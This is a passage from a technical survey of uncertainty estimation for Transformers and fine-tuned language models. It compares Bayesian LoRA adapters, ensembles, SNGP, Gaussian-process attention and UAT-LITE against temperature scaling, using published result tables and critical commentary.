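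*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses variational inference instead. It learns a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of $A$ but a single value for each entry of $B$. LoRA starts with $B$ at zero so that fine-tuning begins from the original model, and noise in $B$ would disturb that model from the first step. Keeping $B$ free of noise also halves the extra memory. The entries of the full matrix $W$ still vary together because, through $B$, each random entry of $A$ affects a whole column of $W$.

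Later methods mostly try to do the same with fewer parameters or less training. ScalaBL (2025) inserts a vector of 8 random numbers between $B$ and $A$, so a 4,096-column matrix needs 8 standard deviations where BLoB needs 32,768. Training-Free Bayesianization, or TFB (2025), takes a trained adapter and searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves its log loss on the training data almost unchanged.

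### The adapters against a fitted temperature

Yang and colleagues held back a fifth of the training data and used it to fit either a temperature or the strength of the Laplace prior. The questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false.

| Dataset | Log loss, ordinary adapter | Log loss, temperature | Log loss, Laplace | ECE, temperature | ECE, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (small) | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.128 | 0.078 |
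| Winogrande (medium) | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.046 | 0.075 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| BoolQ | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.025 | 0.019 |

Laplace-LoRA had slightly lower log loss than temperature scaling on all six datasets. Temperature scaling alone achieved between 85% and 99% of Laplace-LoRA's reduction in log loss on five of them, and 44% on OpenBookQA.

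The Laplace method has another advantage, which is that it can set its prior from the training data and so doesn't need a calibration set. Used that way, it had a lower log loss on four of the six datasets than temperature scaling did with held-out data. (The two experiments stopped training at different points, so this comparison is rough.)

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison on newer models. The table gives log losses for Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Winogrande, a dataset in which the task is to choose which of two words fills a blank, has training sets of several sizes.

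| Method | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Winogrande, 160 training examples | Winogrande, 2,558 | Winogrande, 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.833 | 0.350 | 3.030 | 1.415 | 0.362 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.277 | 0.221 | 0.636 | 0.516 | 0.369 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.839 | 0.361 | 2.994 | 1.132 | 0.359 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.640 | 0.285 | 2.540 | 0.738 | 0.358 |
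| Laplace-LoRA | 0.853 | 0.245 | 0.652 | 0.466 | 0.338 |
| BLoB | 0.258 | 0.217 | 0.722 | 0.439 | 0.356 |
| ScalaBL | 0.264 | 0.210 | 0.803 | 0.438 | 0.390 |
| TFB | 0.578 | 0.268 | 2.060 | 0.993 | 0.361 |

BLoB and ScalaBL slightly beat temperature scaling on the first two datasets. With 10,234 training examples, nearly all the methods performed similarly. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and fit a temperature, and that Bayesian adapters are most useful when training data are scarce. These results only partly support the second conclusion. With 160 examples, temperature scaling had the lowest log loss of all the methods, but BLoB had a better Brier score (0.390 against 0.413) and its accuracy was two percentage points higher.

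The Winogrande comparison has some problems that favor temperature scaling and some that hurt it. Temperature scaling had 30,164 held-out questions to fit on, nearly 200 times as many as the smallest training set, and anyone with that many labels would train on most of them. But the fitted temperatures don't seem to have suited the test questions. With the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, log loss after temperature scaling was between 0.704 and 0.750 for the four training sets in the table's range, worse than the 0.693 from answering "50%" to every question. Perhaps the held-out questions differed in kind from the test questions.

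The other problem is that neither study fitted a separate temperature for the ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout. An ensemble with a log loss of 2.540 on a two-way choice is badly overconfident, so its members must share most of their overconfidence. A temperature could remove this shared overconfidence, which averaging can't. These tables therefore don't settle whether an ensemble of adapters adds anything once the ensemble and the single model each have a fitted temperature, the comparison Ashukha and colleagues argued for.

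*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the newest method, reports cutting ECE by up to 84% and log loss by up to 76%, using about 1.2 times the training resources of ordinary LoRA. But in Yang and colleagues' experiments, a single temperature cut ECE by up to 82% and log loss by up to 76%. The two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable, but they show that a large percentage reduction means little without a temperature-scaled baseline.

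Results on other subjects were mixed. Samplawski and colleagues took adapters trained on OpenBookQA's school science questions and tested them on harder questions in five subjects. With Qwen3-8B, temperature scaling had the lowest log loss in every subject except biology. With Qwen3-0.6B, BLoB or ScalaBL was best in every subject except computer science.

The best case for these methods is active learning, which uses the disagreement directly. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled examples for the task of matching a plotted curve to its formula. Each round, they trained an adapter from scratch and added labels for the ten examples with the highest scores. The Bayesian methods used disagreement as the score, while the ordinary and temperature-scaled adapters used total entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower log loss. It isn't clear how much of this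 came from choosing better examples, because the Bayesian adapters may also overfit less on tiny training sets, which Samplawski and colleagues suggest is why ScalaBL did so well.

### Would one larger model do as well?

An ensemble of four networks takes about as much computation as one network four times the size, so it is fairer to compare the ensemble with the larger network than with a single member. On CIFAR-10, Abe and colleagues found that an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks matched one wider network in Brier score, with both scoring 0.084 on the ordinary test images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set.

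The ensemble and the bigger network also improved on largely the same images. Abe and colleagues measured how much each one lowered the Brier score on each image, compared with a single ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary test images and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles. An ensemble's disagreement equals its gain in Brier score, so the images on which its members disagree are largely the ones that a bigger network would also handle better.

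Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a simple and reliable way to improve a network, and point out that it can be hard to train a single network that matches an ensemble. Their closest comparisons involved convolutional image networks, so the result might not carry over to Transformers.

In the language-model tables from Samplawski and colleagues, one adapter on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 was more accurate than ten averaged adapters on the 4-billion-parameter version in all seven text settings tested. On the medium Winogrande set, for example, accuracy was 81.3% against 77.8%. The larger model also needed about a fifth of the computation per answer, since ten passes through 4 billion parameters take as much computation as five through 8 billion. The comparison is rough because the larger model's pretraining may have taught it more, but it matches the choice a team would face in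 practice. Accuracy also doesn't depend on whether anyone fitted a temperature.

### When the members agree and are wrong

A single larger network has only one set of weights, so it can't provide a measure of disagreement between models. How much this matters depends on whether disagreement reflects a lack of knowledge, and there are two reasons to doubt that it does.

Abe and colleagues advise caution in reading an ensemble's disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Their ensembles disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, as the usual account predicts, but the individual members were also less confident on shifted images. On familiar and shifted images where the members were equally confident, the disagreement was nearly the same. Disagreement therefore seems to have carried little information about shift beyond what the members' own probabilities contained.

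A defender of the Bayesian approach can reply that the approximation is to blame for this. Abe and colleagues show that exact Bayesian inference does produce more disagreement away from the training data, even after allowing for noise in the outcomes. Their result also concerns images that still belong to one of the model's classes, so it doesn't rule out that disagreement helps to detect unrelated inputs.

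The other reason is more basic and also applies to exact inference. Johnson and colleagues trained several kinds of model on a large dataset with a yes-or-no outcome whose true probability changed slowly with the input in some places and rapidly in others. A deep ensemble and a Gaussian process (a standard Bayesian model of smooth functions) both smoothed over the rapid changes and reported low uncertainty there, even though their predictions were wrong. The ensemble's members all made the same mistake, so they did not disagree.

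The same happens with the two kinds of biased coin. Suppose the model sees a photograph of each coin, but the photographs are too detailed for the network to pick out the mark that distinguishes the two kinds. The members may disagree about a given coin after few training examples, but after a million they all learn that these coins land heads half the time, and the disagreement falls to 0 bits. Fair coins would also give 0 bits, so disagreement no longer distinguishes them from the biased coins, even though someone who could read the mark would put the probability of heads at 0.95 or 0.05.

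Disagreement among the sets of weights measures uncertainty about which weights are best, given the network's design and inputs. It can reveal uncertainty caused by too little data, but not uncertainty caused by limitations that all the sets share. Large amounts of training data can make the shared limitations harder to detect.

### Predicting two answers at once

Johnson and colleagues instead propose getting evidence from a second independent answer for each training input. For the coins, this means recording two flips of each coin. The model predicts the first flip, then predicts the second given the first.

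If the coin is fair, the first flip contains no information about the second, and the model's probability of heads stays at 0.5. If the coin comes from the mixed batch, a first flip of heads makes it 95% likely that the coin favours heads. The probability that the second flip is also heads is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The rise from 0.5 to 0.905 shows that the model lacked information about the coin, even though no ensemble members disagreed. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student peeking at a classmate's answer, which helps only if the student didn't already know it.

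The rise also shows how much the model was missing. Let $p$ be the model's probability of an answer $y$, and let $q$ be its probability of $y$ as the second answer once it has seen $y$ as the first. Among the inputs that the model can't tell apart, the variance of the true probability of $y$ is

$$V = p\,(q - p).$$

The fair coin gives $V = 0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.5) = 0$. The mixed batch gives $V = 0.5 \times (0.905 - 0.5) = 0.2025 = 0.45^2$, the square of the distance between each coin's true probability and 0.5.

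Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if it reports the right average probability for each such group of inputs and the right variances and covariances around it. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of answers. An engineer can therefore train for it by applying the usual log loss to pairs, without assuming anything about the form of the true probabilities. Higher-order calibration extends this idea to three or more answers per input, which would determine skewness and further properties of the distribution.

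The variance gives guarantees about single answers. If $V$ is 0.0001, then by Chebyshev's inequality at most 4% of the inputs in the group have a true probability more than 0.05 away from the model's. Pairs can also help detect made-up answers, because the mean and variance imply that $y$ has at most a $1 - p/q$ chance of being an answer nobody would really give.

An ordinary probability doesn't distinguish a lack of knowledge from a choice among equally good answers. A language model asked for a distant digit of π might give "it is 7" a probability of 0.1 because it hasn't learned the digit. After being shown an expert's answer of "it is 7", it would raise that probability to nearly 1, so the bound is 0.9 and the answer shouldn't be trusted. The model might also give 0.1 to one of ten equally good ways of phrasing a greeting. Being shown that phrasing once wouldn't change the probability,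 so the bound is 0.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small images that many people labelled independently, and it estimated variance more accurately than several existing methods. They also trained Transformers on pairs of answers in an artificial language task and a navigation task. The method reliably detected false statements and unsafe actions in these tasks, although the training data contained neither.

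Pairs of labels can also test ensembles. Suppose an ensemble gives an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.2025 for the probability of heads in a group of coins. If those figures are right, two flips of the same coin should both come up heads about 45% of the time, compared with 25% if the coins are fair.

The main obstacle is that training requires two independent answers per input, and most datasets have only one. Copying the label is valid only when the question has one possible answer, and then it adds no information. The model learns to repeat the first answer, so $q$ is always 1 and the variance is $p(1-p)$, which can be computed from the ordinary probability. Pairs are therefore most useful where outcomes are partly random, as with ambiguous images or medical prognoses, but nobody can observe the same patient's future twice. The guarantees also require the model to be calibrated on pairs.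 For yes-or-no outcomes, a calibration set of paired labels can replace that assumption, but only for data from the same source.

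## How is uncertainty built into attention and the output layer?

Ensembles and Bayesian adapters measure uncertainty by comparing several sets of weights. Another approach is to change a network's layers so that a single set of weights produces both an answer and a measure of uncertainty. Researchers have done this in the output layer and in attention, most often with Gaussian processes.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and a kernel $K$ measures the similarity. A common choice is $K(x, x') = \exp(-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2/2)$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Given training inputs $X$ with noisy outputs $y$, the prediction at a new input $x$ is a normal distribution with

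$$\text{mean} = K_{xX}(K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance} = K_{xx} - K_{xX}(K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} K_{Xx},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Suppose there is only one training input, its output was 2, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25.

| Distance from the training input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 1.60 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

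The prediction follows the data near the training input, but far from it the prediction returns to the process's prior, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

### An output layer that responds to distance

An ordinary output layer can become more confident as an input moves away from the training data. Each logit is a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer, so the logits can keep growing as an input moves away from the boundary between the classes. Suppose a network has one hidden value, which is near 2 for the cats in the training data and near −2 for the dogs, and the gap between the two logits is twice that value. A typical cat has a gap of 4 and a confidence of 0.98. An input with a hidden value of 20 resembles neither cats nor dogs, but its gap is 40 and its confidence is practically 1.

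Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty rises steadily with an input's distance from the training data. Their argument for this property considers the worst case. The training data contain no information about unrelated inputs, so the true class there might always be the one that hurts the model most. With ten classes, a model that gives one class 0.91 and each of the others 0.01 could then have a Brier score of 1.81. Spreading the probability evenly guarantees a score of 0.90, and no other prediction has a worst case that good. The best overall strategy is therefore a mixture:

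$$p(y \mid x) = p_{\text{familiar}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{familiar}) + \frac{1}{K}\, P(\text{unfamiliar}).$$

If a ten-class model assigns "cat" a probability of 0.95, but there is only a 60% chance that the photograph is of a familiar kind, the mixture lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.61. This calculation requires an estimate of how familiar the input is, which distance can provide.

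The argument is deliberately pessimistic. Liu and colleagues note that CIFAR-10 has a "truck" class but no pickup truck class, and that a sensible model given an image of a pickup truck would assign "truck" a higher probability than "frog".

Their method is called SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. It replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. An exact one would have to invert a matrix with a row for every training example, so SNGP converts the last hidden vector $h$ into $D$ random features,

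$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(-Wh + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are random numbers that never change. The product $\phi(h)^\top \phi(h')$ approximates the kernel, and the logit is $\phi(h)^\top \beta$ with learned weights $\beta$. SNGP then applies the Laplace approximation from the previous section to $\beta$ alone. With two classes,

$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i \phi_i^\top, \qquad v(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x),$$

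where $p_i$ is the model's probability for training example $i$ and $v(x)$ is the variance of the logit for input $x$. Each training example reduces the variance for inputs with similar features. An input whose features resemble nobody else's keeps almost all of its starting variance.

Gillis and Trappenberg explain that, by default, SNGP uses this variance, $v$, to rescale the logits and needs no sampling. For two classes, the standard formula divides the logit by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$. Like the linearised Laplace method, SNGP therefore gives each input its own temperature, so two inputs with the same logits can get different confidences.

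The other change concerns the layers before the output. Distance between hidden vectors is useful only if the network keeps different inputs apart, and networks often map quite different inputs to nearly the same hidden vector. A house number could land among the cats. Each block of a Transformer adds something to its input, $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If a change in the input never changes $g$ by more than $\alpha$ times as much, with $\alpha$ at most 1, then $N$ such blocks keep distances within these bounds:

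$$(1-\alpha)^N \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^N \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Spectral normalisation pushes the network towards such a bound by limiting how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. With 12 blocks and $\alpha = 0.1$, every distance stays between 0.28 and 3.1 times its original size. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the range is from 0.0002 to 130, which guarantees very little. But a tight limit lets each block change its input only slightly, which hurts accuracy, so Liu and colleagues recommend a looser one that preserves distances approximately. In their two-dimensional demonstration, a network with only one of the two changes was still overconfident far from the training data.

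The first SNGP paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), tested the method on CIFAR images and, using the Transformer BERT, on requests to a conversational assistant, some of which were outside the assistant's scope. SNGP was competitive with a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unrelated inputs, and it ran about as fast as a single network.

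Gillis and Trappenberg count SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, but point out that it doesn't capture the disagreement between the solutions that ensemble members reach. Distance awareness also wouldn't help with the biased coins in the previous section. Photographs of those coins are common in the training data, so SNGP would give them a low variance even though the network can't read the mark that distinguishes the two kinds.

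### Attention as a Gaussian process

SNGP adds uncertainty only at the end of the network. Chen and Li (2023), in *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes*, add it in every attention layer. They start from kernel attention, which replaces the softmax weights with a kernel:

$$\text{new}_i = \sum_j K(q_i, k_j)\, v_j.$$

This has the same form as the mean of a sparse Gaussian process, which summarises its data with a few representative inputs $Z$. Its mean at $x$ is $K_{xZ} K_{ZZ}^{-1} m$, where $m$ contains the mean outputs at $Z$. If the queries play the part of $x$, the keys of $Z$ and the values of $K_{ZZ}^{-1} m$, the two expressions are identical. The attention output is then the mean of a normal distribution, and the theory also provides a variance:

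$$\Sigma = K_{qq} + K_{qk} K_{kk}^{-1} (S - K_{kk}) K_{kk}^{-1} K_{kq},$$

where $S$ is the covariance of the outputs at the keys.

In self-attention the keys are different for every text or image, so the model would have to invert a new matrix each time. Chen and Li avoid this by computing the variance from a separate set of global keys, which the model learns during training and uses for all inputs. The variance then reflects how much a token differs from the global keys. With a single global key and $S = 0.1$, the variance is 0.10 for a token identical to the key, 0.67 at a distance of 1, and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

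Each layer samples an output from its normal distribution and passes it on, so uncertainty in early layers affects later ones. For $T$ tokens, computation grows with $T^2$ in ordinary attention, $T^3$ in the first version of the method, and $T^2 M$ in the version with $M$ global keys. With 500 tokens and 60 global keys, these terms equal 0.25 million, 125 million and 15 million.

A Gaussian process also requires a symmetric kernel, so the queries and keys must use the same matrix. In an ordinary Transformer, "bank" can have a high score for "river" while "river" has a low one for "bank", but kernel attention gives the same score in both directions. *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation* (Bui, Tran Huu and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by treating queries and keys as two correlated Gaussian processes, and reports better results than earlier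 Gaussian process Transformers.

A bigger practical problem is that no pretrained model used kernel attention, so Chen and Li had to train every network from scratch. On two image and two text datasets, their method was generally better calibrated than the other single-model methods and similarly accurate. They also compared eight methods on six tests of detecting unrelated images. Their method ranked 4.5 on average, ahead of SNGP (5.3) and an ordinary Transformer (6.2), but far behind a deep ensemble of ordinary Transformers (1.7). An ensemble of their own models ranked best, at 1.3.

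Chen and Li left temperature scaling out of their tests on shifted data because it is meant to calibrate in-distribution predictions. That is true, but people often use temperature-scaled models on shifted data, and they can't learn from these tests whether Gaussian process attention would be better.

### The designs on the same small Transformer

In *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the designs on the same Transformer architecture. Their method approximates the attention kernel with random features, much as SNGP does in its output layer, so it scales linearly with the number of tokens. The table gives log loss on three image and three text datasets.

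| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 20 Newsgroups | Hyperpartisan | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 0.317 | 0.837 | 0.316 | 1.483 | 0.538 | 0.599 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.304 | 0.814 | 0.305 | 1.224 | 0.527 | 0.555 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.317 | 0.819 | 0.323 | 1.388 | 0.558 | 0.535 |
| SNGP | 0.282 | 0.807 | 0.299 | 1.381 | 0.511 | 0.641 |
| Sparse Gaussian process attention | 0.313 | 0.948 | 0.483 | 1.291 | 0.548 | 0.592 |
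| Random-feature attention | 0.252 | 0.713 | 0.292 | 1.316 | 0.501 | 0.546 |

Temperature scaling had a lower log loss than Chen and Li's sparse Gaussian process attention on all six datasets. The ranking looks very different on expected calibration error (ECE). On CIFAR-10, sparse Gaussian process attention had an ECE of 0.025, against 0.062 for temperature scaling, but it classified only 66.5% of the images correctly, compared with 71.5% for temperature scaling.

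SNGP beat temperature scaling on four datasets, mostly by small margins. The random-feature method beat temperature scaling on five. Part of that advantage came from accuracy, which rose from 71.5% to 75.9% on CIFAR-10. Nobody fitted a temperature to the uncertainty-aware models, so the rest could come from better information or better scaling. The temperature-scaled baseline may also be weaker than it should be. Its ECE on 20 Newsgroups was still 0.152, whereas Wang and colleagues reduced theirs to 0.031 on the same dataset with a different network.

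Mahfoozi and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 models on corrupted images. At the highest severity, SNGP was no better than the ordinary Transformer, with an ECE of 0.207 against 0.209 and a slightly higher log loss. The random-feature method had the lowest log loss at every severity and an ECE of 0.160 at the highest. They also left temperature scaling out of these tests.

Attention-level uncertainty can show where in an image the model is uncertain, which a single confidence score for the whole image can't. When Mahfoozi and colleagues added noise to 12 of an image's 256 patches, the variance rose mainly around those patches.

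### UAT-LITE: changing attention without retraining

Most people who build a text classifier start from a pretrained model, so a method that works without retraining would be much more useful to them. Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, offer one for BERT and similar models. The program runs each input through the model ten times with dropout on. From these passes it measures how much the vector that represents each token at the start of the network varies:

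$$U_j = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} \text{std}_m\bigl(z_{jk}^{(m)}\bigr),$$

where $z_{jk}^{(m)}$ is the $k$-th of the $d$ values for token $j$ in pass $m$. It then reduces the raw attention scores $a_{ij}$ before the softmax:

$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = a_{ij} \exp(-\lambda u_{ij}),$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. Each pass uses the estimate of $U$ from the passes before it, so the first pass leaves the scores alone. At the end, the program averages the logits from all ten passes.

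The term $u_{ij}$ can be the variability of the token that is gathering information ($U_i$, the query), of the token that supplies it ($U_j$, the key), or their sum. UAT-LITE uses $U_i$ by default, which multiplies all of the querying token's scores by the same number and so amounts to raising the temperature of that token's attention. This differs from Hossain and colleagues' description of UAT-LITE as giving less weight to unstable tokens.

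Using $U_j$ singles out unstable tokens, but it can wrongly increase their weight when their scores are negative. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and −2, and only the third is unstable. Multiplying its score by a factor of 0.5 raises the score from −2 to −1 and the weight from 0.016 to 0.042. In the experiments, this version had the lowest ECE on two of three datasets but sharply reduced accuracy on the third.

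It is also doubtful that $U$ measures a lack of knowledge. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 sets a value $z$ to zero a tenth of the time and otherwise divides it by 0.9, which gives a standard deviation of $|z|/3$. Over many passes, $U_j$ therefore approaches a third of the average absolute value in the token's starting vector. That vector depends on the word and its position, but not on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" in the same position gets the same $U$ whether or not the context makes its meaning clear.

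Hossain and colleagues checked whether $U$ merely tracked the size of the vector and found almost no correlation. This is probably because BERT normalises these vectors to similar sizes, which leaves the differences in $U$ mostly to chance. If the values average about 1 in size, the default multiplies every attention score by about 0.85. This would fit with their finding that changing the penalty formula, the definition of $U$ or $\lambda$ made little difference.

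### UAT-LITE against a fitted temperature

Hossain and colleagues compared ten methods on three text tasks. In SQuAD 2.0, the model judges whether a passage contains the answer to a question. In MNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In SST-2, it judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The table gives the ECE for each method.

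| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| UAT-LITE | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.101 |
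| Monte Carlo dropout, UAT-LITE's rates | 0.186 | 0.109 | 0.054 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.089 |
| Variational last layer | 0.119 | 0.096 | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| SNGP | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

The paper's abstract gives an average relative reduction in ECE of about 20% compared with ordinary BERT, but the averages in the table imply 10%. Averaging the three relative changes gives 6%, because ECE fell by 12% on SQuAD 2.0 and 22% on MNLI but rose by 15% on SST-2.

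UAT-LITE did better than using dropout at the same rates with standard attention, which Hossain and colleagues take as evidence that the attention step produces the gain. But ordinary Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes had a lower ECE than UAT-LITE on all three tasks. Temperature scaling cut the average ECE by 66%, and adding UAT-LITE did not reduce it further.

SNGP's result looks too good. With 5,937 SQuAD 2.0 test questions, even a perfectly calibrated model of typical accuracy would have an ECE of roughly 0.003 to 0.005 by chance, and more if its confidences fell into several bins. Hossain and colleagues warn that SNGP's calibration can depend on implementation details. They also don't report its accuracy or log loss in this comparison, so its confidences may be as uninformative as those from mean replacement.

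Other results in the paper are hard to reconcile with the main comparison. In a test of several pretrained models, UAT-LITE reduced BERT's ECE on SQuAD from 0.130 to 0.062, a far larger drop than the one in the table, from 0.187 to 0.165. For BERT-large, which has three times as many weights, ECE rose from 0.152 to 0.172.

The models were also weak. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was about 72%, while a fine-tuned model of its size usually reaches about 84%. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, its accuracy was 25%, the same as guessing among four options. Hossain and colleagues report that UAT-LITE with temperature scaling lowered ECE on MedQA from 0.033 to 0.007, but a model that guesses can get a low ECE by always reporting 25% confidence.

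UAT-LITE is also slow. It took 1,427 milliseconds instead of 63 to process a batch of 32 texts, which is 22.7 times as long. Temperature scaling added less than a millisecond.

### UAT-LITE on shifted text

MNLI has a matched test set, from the same kinds of text as the training data, and a mismatched one, from other kinds. Hossain and colleagues fitted the temperature on in-distribution data and used that temperature on both.

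| Method | ECE, matched | ECE, mismatched | Accuracy, matched | Accuracy, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.081 | 0.056 | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.015 | 0.021 | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.059 | 0.033 | 70.9% | 74.0% |
| UAT-LITE | 0.065 | 0.040 | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 0.016 | 0.020 | 71.1% | 73.9% |

The fitted temperature worked almost as well on the mismatched texts as on the matched ones. But this was an easy test, because the models were more accurate on the mismatched texts.

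They then used four datasets that differ more from the training data. HANS contains sentence pairs designed to make shortcuts such as counting shared words fail, and ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to fool language models. SNLI's pairs come from photo captions, and IMDb consists of film reviews. Each cell gives the ECE followed by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better for both.

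| Method | HANS | ANLI | SNLI | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.309, 0.529 | 0.421, 0.713 | 0.068, 0.177 | 0.100, 0.064 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.228, 0.527 | 0.341, 0.713 | 0.018, 0.176 | 0.044, 0.064 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.251, 0.532 | 0.392, 0.714 | 0.033, 0.175 | 0.096, 0.070 |
| UAT-LITE | 0.240, 0.539 | 0.404, 0.713 | 0.047, 0.179 | 0.105, 0.069 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 0.191, 0.539 | 0.344, 0.712 | 0.020, 0.178 | 0.050, 0.069 |

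AURC should fall if uncertainty inside attention helps a model give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, but UAT-LITE's AURC was higher than ordinary BERT's on three datasets and the same on ANLI. UAT-LITE with temperature scaling had the lowest ECE on HANS by a clear margin. But the models' accuracy was no better than guessing on HANS (about 48% with two possible answers) or ANLI (31% with three), so there were hardly any answers better than guesses for a confidence threshold to select.

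Hossain and colleagues focus more on results at fixed confidence thresholds. This table gives the share of inputs with confidence above 0.9, and then the accuracy on those inputs.

| Method | HANS | ANLI | SNLI | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 22%, 48% | 21%, 27% | 26%, 90% | 78%, 89% |
| Temperature scaling | 6%, 40% | 5%, 24% | 6%, 92% | 60%, 93% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9%, 44% | 15%, 24% | 18%, 92% | 74%, 89% |
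| UAT-LITE | 7%, 45% | 18%, 26% | 20%, 91% | 77%, 89% |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 2%, 34% | 7%, 24% | 7%, 94% | 58%, 93% |

UAT-LITE usually answers more questions than temperature scaling at the same confidence threshold, which the UAT-LITE paper counts as an advantage. Most of that difference disappears if the threshold is lowered for temperature scaling. On SNLI, ordinary BERT answered 25.8% of the questions at a threshold of 0.9 and got 90.1% of them right. After temperature scaling, it answered 25.1% at a threshold of 0.8 and got 90.3% of them right. On HANS and ANLI, answering more questions is not an advantage, because most of the confident answers were wrong.

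UAT-LITE's most striking gain was on the half of HANS where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on those pairs rose from about 25% to 38%. Overall accuracy stayed at 48%, so it must have fallen on the other half, from about 71% to 59%. UAT-LITE seems to have made the model answer "does not follow" more often without making it better at telling the two cases apart.

Hossain and colleagues call UAT-LITE and temperature scaling complementary, because UAT-LITE changes how the model combines information, while temperature scaling only rescales the result. They recommend using both when calibrated probabilities matter, and suggest saving UAT-LITE for offline work or for a few high-risk inputs. In their results, though, the combination was about as well calibrated as temperature scaling alone and took more than 20 times as long. The remaining argument for UAT-LITE is that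 it gives a measure of uncertainty for each token, but this argument depends on whether $U$ is meaningful.

### Converting a trained model

Two other methods from 2026 also start from a trained model but train something new on top of it. In *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) criticize Gaussian process attention for handling each layer separately. The layers between the attention layers have no uncertainty of their own, and Dao and colleagues found that the correlation between early and late features faded quickly in such a model.

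The DIRECTOR method first regroups the Transformer's operations so that every block ends with attention. This doesn't change what the model computes, but it means each block can be read as a normal distribution over the next features given the current ones. A chain of such steps resembles a diffusion model, which generates an image from noise through many small random changes. DIRECTOR then trains one small network to imitate all the steps and, at the same time, to predict the labels. To classify an input, it runs the steps with fresh random noise and passes the final features to the output layer.

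On CIFAR-10 and on a test of grammatical judgement, DIRECTOR had higher accuracy and a lower ECE than the models it started from. Its vision network also had 2.7 million parameters instead of 6.2 million. But DIRECTOR is a new model that must be trained on the full training set (45,000 images for CIFAR-10), whereas temperature scaling needs only a calibration set. The original models had just five to seven layers, so we don't yet know whether the method works for large ones.

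Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, leave the trained model as it is and change only how its logits become probabilities. Their method produces a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. It has one positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class:

$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k.$$

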